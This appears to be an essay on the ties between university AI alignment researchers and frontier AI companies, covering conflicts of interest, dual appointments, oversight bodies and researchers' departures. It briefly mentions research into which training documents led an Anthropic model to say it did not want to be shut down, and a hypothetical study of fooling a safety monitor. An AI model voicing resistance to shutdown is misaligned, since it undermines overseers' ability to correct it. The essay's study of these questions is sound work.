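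The study has some weaknesses as evidence on alignment. Its alignment category includes making models "functional" and "helpful", which is partly ordinary product development. Other alignment research would fall into different categories. Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of lie detectors, for example, would probably count as interpretability. The study also included only papers that mentioned language models or a similar term. That leaves out work on assistance games that doesn't involve language models, which is the sort of research universities might pursue on their own.

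Records of company research are also incomplete. OpenAlex, the database Strauss and colleagues mainly used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. Their data also lack the main version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Companies don't publish all their research, and Google DeepMind published noticeably fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. A company may therefore have a team working on a topic that its papers don't cover.

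The direction of influence between the companies and the universities is also unclear. Strauss and colleagues suggest that concern about existential risk shaped the companies' research and eventually reached universities through centres such as CHAI. But CHAI opened in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, and a count of papers that begins in 2020 can't show where the ideas started. They also report "surprisingly little" co-authorship between the companies and the universities, but give no figure. If they are right, Bowman's and Grosse's joint projects are less typical than they look.

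### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured co-authorship between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities, not between universities and companies. They associate AI safety with deceptive models and catastrophic risk, while AI ethics deals with present harms such as discrimination.

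They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, followed by a check with a language model, reduced these to 6,442. Each paper then received a score:

safety terms matched ÷ all safety and ethics terms matched

A paper that matched three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. Papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety (2,874), those that scored 0 as pure ethics (2,959) and the rest as mixed (609). Authors received a score from their papers in the same way.

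Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same category. Chains of co-authors of up to five steps linked 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the category labels at random.

The division is real, but some of the numbers make it look deeper than it is. The 1 percent of authors with the most co-authorship links lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller present as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 53 percent with shuffled labels, so most of it comes from a few people having a great many co-authors. And 51 percent of the authors in the network had at least some work that matched terms from both sides.

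The definition of safety matters even more. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a narrower definition than Roytburg and Miller did, and classed research on the robustness of ordinary models separately. Only 27.3 percent of the papers they had labelled as safety met the narrower definition. Most of their safety community may therefore be people whom few would call alignment researchers.

Together, these results give only limited support to the idea that universities study ethics while companies study alignment. Strauss and colleagues' data show that bias research comes mostly from universities, but Roytburg and Miller did not record where authors worked. The professors described in earlier sections also work on alignment, not on bias. A strong academic tradition in AI ethics would not show that there is a similar tradition in academic alignment research.

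Silva found that safety research, even by the narrower definition, grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers at ten leading academic conferences in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, or from roughly 35 papers to 1,290. This is some evidence that departures aren't emptying the field, but it doesn't show how many of the authors work at universities, and company researchers publish at the same conferences.

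### Why nobody has counted alignment researchers directly

Alignment researchers are hard to identify in the employment studies because alignment is not a standard field. Akcigit and colleagues could identify computer vision specialists because their database labels computer vision papers, but it has no label for alignment. Their data also end in the year Anthropic was founded. Miserocchi and colleagues have later data, but they do not count a student who joins Anthropic as having moved to a top company.

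The studies of papers can identify safety research but don't track the people who write it. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to a single institution, so someone with two posts, like Boaz Barak, can be counted at only one of them. Barak could only be counted at OpenAI, because Harvard is not among the six universities in the sample. Neither are Toronto and UT Austin, so the sample also leaves out the university work of Grosse, Duvenaud and Aaronson.

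Someone could count the moves directly by taking the researchers whose papers Silva classified as safety research, looking up their careers as Miserocchi and colleagues did, and adding OpenAI and Anthropic to the list of companies. Leaves and joint posts would be harder to count, because career profiles often omit them and university pages can be years out of date. The count would also need to include the alignment professors who never left. Nobody knows how many there are, and without that number a complete list of departures would not show what share of professors had left.

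## Whether people tied to a lab can judge it independently

A professor who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest when a journal asks them to review a paper that exposes a flaw in the company's models, because recommending the paper could cost them money. A professor who works at the company four days a week and supervises five doctoral students has a conflict of commitment. They may be fair, but they have only one day a week for their students, a course and other department work.

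Selling the company shares would end a professor's conflict of interest, and cutting the company job to one day a week would leave more time for students, but neither change would solve both problems. Scott Aaronson, for example, had no shares in OpenAI but still worried about the undergraduates who had counted on his course.

In *"No more than one day per week" seems simple enough*, Samsa (2020) defines a conflict of interest as the effect of one outside relationship on one action, and a conflict of commitment as the combined effect of all of a professor's outside relationships on whether they can do their main job. Three small advisory roles could add up to a conflict of commitment even if each was harmless alone. Samsa also counts money as part of a conflict of commitment, because a large enough payment can divide a person's loyalty even if the work takes little time.

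### The 2018 argument over dual affiliation

In the summer of 2018, Facebook was opening AI laboratories near universities and hiring professors who kept their academic posts, an arrangement it called dual affiliation. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, spent 80 percent of his time at the company and remained a professor at New York University. Three computer science professors, Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, criticized the practice in a blog post, *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*. They argued that it harms students and holds back research and innovation, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018).

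The following year, a working group of academics and a Microsoft researcher studied such posts. Their report, *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel, Rexford and colleagues, 2019), drew on interviews with senior people in universities, companies and government. Professors had commonly spent a day a week consulting, but by 2019 they often spent half the week at a company, or four days out of five, sometimes with no end date. The group had heard of students who quietly complained that they saw little of their adviser because their own research wasn't on the company's problems. Other students chose those problems to get more of the adviser's time.

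An adviser with a stake in a company also has a reason to steer students towards its problems, and students may find it hard to refuse because they depend heavily on their advisers. However, Patel and colleagues collected anecdotes and said they had no objective measure of how common these problems were.

LeCun defended dual affiliation in a post for Facebook (2018). He wrote that professors in the programme still taught, advised students and published regularly, and that professors of medicine, law and business had long worked this way. Facebook also gave millions of dollars to the universities it hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising money. He told Fortune (2018) that professors got engineering support they couldn't get at a university, and that it would be "stupid" for Facebook to destroy the supply of students it hoped to hire. According to GeekWire, he said the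 company took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive about IP".

Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook that year, told Axios that the company's researchers chose their own topics and could publish results that made it look bad. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, proposed a compromise: professors would split their time equally between the university and the company.

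LeCun's point about the supply of students is weaker than it sounds, because every company that needed universities to keep training people could still hire a professor and leave the other companies to worry about the next generation. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington called this a tragedy of the commons. Facebook's limit of one or two professors per university wouldn't help if its competitors each hired two more.

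The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because an AI professor's students may not be allowed to see any of the professor's work for the company. A professor of surgery who operates at a teaching hospital is usually practising the skill the students came to learn, and they can watch.

Times Higher Education's *Dual appointments ‘fail to improve’ collaboration with industry* (2018) describes a study of 7,773 European researchers, which found that joint posts did not bring universities and companies closer together, though their defenders often say they do. Researchers jointly employed by companies were less likely to work with partners outside academia. The sample covered researchers in general, though, and AI companies have more to offer an academic partner than most employers do.

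### What closed and expensive models change

LeCun's argument about resources has become stronger since 2018. Patel and colleagues used the example of BERT, a Google language model with hundreds of millions of parameters. Renting the computers for a single training run cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Patel and colleagues thought that few, if any, professors could work at that scale without a company's help. The largest model that Roger Grosse and his colleagues studied at Anthropic four years later had 52 billion parameters.

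His argument about openness has weakened. Facebook's laboratory published its work and let others use its patents, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights and training data of their best models to themselves. Other researchers can test Grosse's method on models they can download, but they can't check which documents led an Anthropic model to say it didn't want to be shut down. Science normally relies on replication to catch the mistakes of people with a stake in the result. When a study uses a closed model, readers have to take more on trust, even though its authors have closer ties to the company.

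The critics' argument about students applies whether or not models are open, but closed models make the problem worse. A student whose thesis requires an unreleased model needs the company's continued permission to finish it. Harvard's firewall avoids this dependence but makes some theses impossible.

Dual affiliation looks better, though, if the alternative is full-time leave. Recht, Forsyth and Efros compared a professor who was away four days a week with one who was always there. Many of the professors who went to AI companies in 2026 left their departments completely for two years. Boaz Barak still teaches at Harvard alongside his job at OpenAI, while Samuel Bowman stopped taking students when he went on leave. Barak seems to have an arrangement close to Etzioni's equal split, which is clearly better for Harvard's students than having him away full-time.

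### Effects on what people study, publish and say

Companies change what people study, and the best evidence comes from researchers who work for a university and a company at the same time. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) identified 3,965 such researchers in AI, who had written 77,847 papers. At leading conferences, papers involving a company received 115 citations on average, compared with 38 for the rest. Most of the gap arose because companies hire people whose papers attract attention anyway. But when Yue compared papers by the same person and adjusted for differences between fields, those written with a company team still received 12 to 44 percent more citations than those written with a university team.

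Company involvement also made people more likely to work on subjects such as natural language processing and less likely to work on problems from medicine, biochemistry or physics. Yue explains both results with a simple model in which a university researcher chooses the project with the greatest scientific value. A company shifts this choice towards projects useful to it, but provides resources that make the chosen project more successful.

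Suppose a researcher has two ideas. One is to test whether users can fool a company's safety monitor, which is worth 10 to science and 2 to the company. The other is a cheaper way to run the monitor, worth 8 to science and 9 to the company. The researcher would run the test at a university but make the monitor cheaper at the company, where extra computing power and engineers raise that project's scientific value by half, to 12. The company paper attracts more attention than the test would have, but nobody learns whether users can fool the monitor.

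The higher citation counts therefore don't settle the argument in LeCun's favour. They measure how much other researchers use a paper, so they leave out the papers that nobody wrote. They may also partly reflect a famous company's publicity.

People can feel this pull without having a job at a company or anything to declare on a disclosure form. Stephen Casper, who led the long review of training from human feedback and is now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks the mere prospect of being hired can narrow what people study and recommend. Speaking from his old office at MIT, he said that most people on the floor had some idea of a future in which they worked for Anthropic, according to Jewish World Review.

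What researchers publish depends more directly on the employer. Malik said that Facebook let its AI researchers publish unflattering results, but employees of Facebook and YouTube have since alleged that their companies kept research on harm to users private, and some have leaked evidence. Both accounts can be true, because long-term research is unlikely to embarrass the company, while a study of whether its product hurts people easily could. A frontier lab's safety team tests the product, so it is in a similar position to the people who studied harm to users.

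People who move to companies also publish far fewer papers, but outsiders can't tell how much of the drop comes from companies blocking papers and how much from researchers writing fewer. Companies can influence other people's publications too. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites earlier research on how industry influence over a leading AI fairness conference led to conflicts of interest in its peer review.

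Public statements are the easiest evidence to observe, but it is hardest to tell from them whether someone is independent. OpenAI's former agreements against criticising the company obviously restrained what people said, and David Duvenaud has publicly criticised Anthropic since returning to Toronto, where he works on a subject of his own. But people can also sincerely come to share a company's views. Farnam Street's *Can one person successfully play different roles* reproduces the abstract of a psychology study which found that affiliation with an interested party easily sways people's judgments, even when they have clear incentives to be objective. If that is also true of AI researchers, a lab employee who says "nobody has ever told me what to say" may be honest and still biased.

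A university post doesn't guarantee clear judgment either. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says that while a professor at the University of Montreal he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings about AI because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

### Two professors who help oversee the labs

Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which has more power over individual models than any other professor-led body at a frontier lab. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require extra safety measures and stop a model's release.

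The same agreement changed Kolter's position. OpenAI became a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit foundation. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote in them, so he has access to information without sharing responsibility for the company's commercial results.

In a 2025 interview, he declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee rarely needs its powers or is reluctant to use them. The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff to tell it what a model can do.

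The foundation has to report its directors' pay in an annual tax filing, so figures for 2026 won't appear before 2027. Kolter's stake in Gray Swan AI may matter more. He co-founded the company, which tests models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks, so he has a financial reason to want labs to spend more on safety testing. That is a better bias for a safety chair than the opposite one, but his stake would be a problem if OpenAI were choosing between Gray Swan and a competitor.

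In October 2026, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leaders on the risks and social effects of AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The trust doesn't approve individual models. If its members think the company is being reckless, their strongest response is to change who runs it. Anthropic designed the trust so that its members would have no financial stake in the company, but it is unclear whether Stubbs receives a fee for serving.

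Before joining the trust, Stubbs was senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped to obtain access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, and to write guidance on using them. His appointment to the trust was announced less than three weeks after the announcement that he was stepping down as adviser. There is no evidence that he favoured Anthropic while he was advising Harvard, but people don't usually join such a body without earlier discussion, and it isn't public when that discussion began.

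He also remains on the FAS committee on generative AI. Harvard could have him sit out any decision about buying Claude or a competing product, but it is unclear whether it does. His successor as FAS adviser, the astronomer Douglas Finkbeiner, also had ties to Anthropic, having spent the previous year on leave working with the company.

Harvard's policy on outside activities may require professors in the Faculty of Arts and Sciences to disclose outside pay for review. Harvard Medical School requires its professors to report even unpaid outside employment, because allegiance to a company, like money, can influence their judgment. The medical school's reasoning fits an oversight post better, since a trustee without shares may still become attached to the organisation. But both kinds of report go to the university, so they are little help to a reader deciding how far to trust a professor's opinion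 of Claude.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's case is more worrying than Stubbs's. Cuéllar, a member of Harvard's highest governing body, served on Anthropic's trust from January to August 2026, then left to become the company's first global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers the trust is supposed to watch. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before taking a job there would remove much of that temptation.

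### Whether people who care about safety should leave

Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on October 8, 2026, as an appeal to researchers he had trained or influenced. He argues that the companies are racing to build self-improving systems that nobody yet knows how to control. He thinks their safety work isn't slowing this race enough, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate it in time. He also thinks researchers have somewhere better to go. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and when he wrote, Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

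Companies defend the AI race by saying that China or a less responsible competitor would otherwise win it. Bengio rejects this argument, citing evidence that the United States, China and the companies are all unprepared to build AI safely.

The danger is that careful people leave and the companies carry on without them. Bengio acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. One researcher's resignation changes a lab only by the difference between that researcher and their replacement, who may care less about safety. The argument for leaving is stronger if many people leave together, or if those who leave say publicly what they have seen. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he is openly recruiting for his own organisation.

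Carlsmith agreed with much of this when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He thought the technology had at least a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He took the job anyway because he judged it by what he could change there, not by whether Anthropic was good for the world overall. His job was to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. If powerful models are coming whether or not he helps, their values matter a great deal.

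Carlsmith's reasoning depends on him noticing if the job stops being worth it, and his employer may affect that judgment. He shared his post with Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, although he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. The post is hardly flattering to the company, so there is little reason to think they softened it. But he wrote it before he started work there, so it can't show whether the job has affected his judgment. At Open Philanthropy, his team had tried to explain its views on AI so fully that a reader who distrusted its staff could find the mistakes. Doing this is harder at a company where some of the evidence is confidential.

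Bengio and Carlsmith mostly disagree about the effect of adding one more careful person to a lab's safety team. Carlsmith is right to stay if that person makes the next model safer, but Bengio has the better case if their work mainly helps the company release it sooner. Nobody has measured this, and the answer probably varies from job to job. In two years at OpenAI, Aaronson produced a watermark that the company never released, while someone who writes the principles that Claude is trained on can at least expect Anthropic to use them.

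Some people try to keep their access to AI companies without working for one. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging, so choosing a better company doesn't solve the problem. An outside evaluator can publish conclusions that an employee might have to keep quiet, but it depends on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes a report can cooperate less next time.

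Independence can also reduce a person's influence on politicians. A friend on Capitol Hill told Casper that lawmakers preferred to hear from experts with some link to industry. He responded in May 2026 by announcing that he would never work for a large technology company.

### What universities and journals have tried

Disclosure is the most common remedy, but computer science has been slow to adopt it. Patel and colleagues noted in 2019 that medical journals such as *JAMA* had much stronger rules on authors' financial interests than computing research did. Weak disclosure rules make professors' ties to large technology companies harder to trace. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) tried to trace them from public information. Among computer science professors who had published on AI ethics, it found 32 with a past or present financial tie and one with none, but could not determine whether another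 16 had one.

The same study found that 10 of 17 position papers on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with such a tie. It defined ties broadly, counting old consulting jobs and faculty awards, so the result doesn't show that the companies shaped what the papers argued. Microsoft's gift to the NYU alignment group would probably count under that definition too.

Even full disclosure may not correct the bias. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more than when they kept it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Volunteers who were told allowed for some of the bias but not enough, and they guessed less accurately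 than those who weren't told. A paper on AI safety is very different because other experts can examine its argument, but the experiment is still a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

Other remedies limit the arrangement itself. The University of Illinois requires professors to get written approval before taking on outside work that might conflict with their jobs (*Managing Faculty Appointments and Conflicts*). MIT gives harm to teaching and mentoring as an example of a conflict of commitment, so a department can object even if no money is involved.

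Princeton's conditions for joint posts in 2020 were among the most specific. Notes from a discussion there, *Industry's Influence on Academia* (2020), say that posts could last three years and that the university could renew them if the professor stayed involved on campus. The company job had to be nearby, produce open research and bring some benefit to the university, such as data for its students. The speaker thought Google's offer to advise doctoral students as well as pay for them went too far, because every student should have a Princeton adviser.

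These conditions address the main complaints about students, but nobody seems to have tested whether they work. They would also be hard to apply to today's safety teams, because a frontier lab can't promise open research on an unreleased model, and a professor with a three-year limit may resign when it runs out. The Princeton notes describe another problem that no contract can remove. Some professors with no connection to Google's laboratory in the town worried that people would doubt their independence when they criticised Google's competitors.

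Rules on publication have a similar gap. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences lets its professors consult for companies only if the arrangement doesn't stop them from publishing research done at Harvard. That protects their university work, but a safety researcher's most important findings may come from the company's models, and the company controls those findings.
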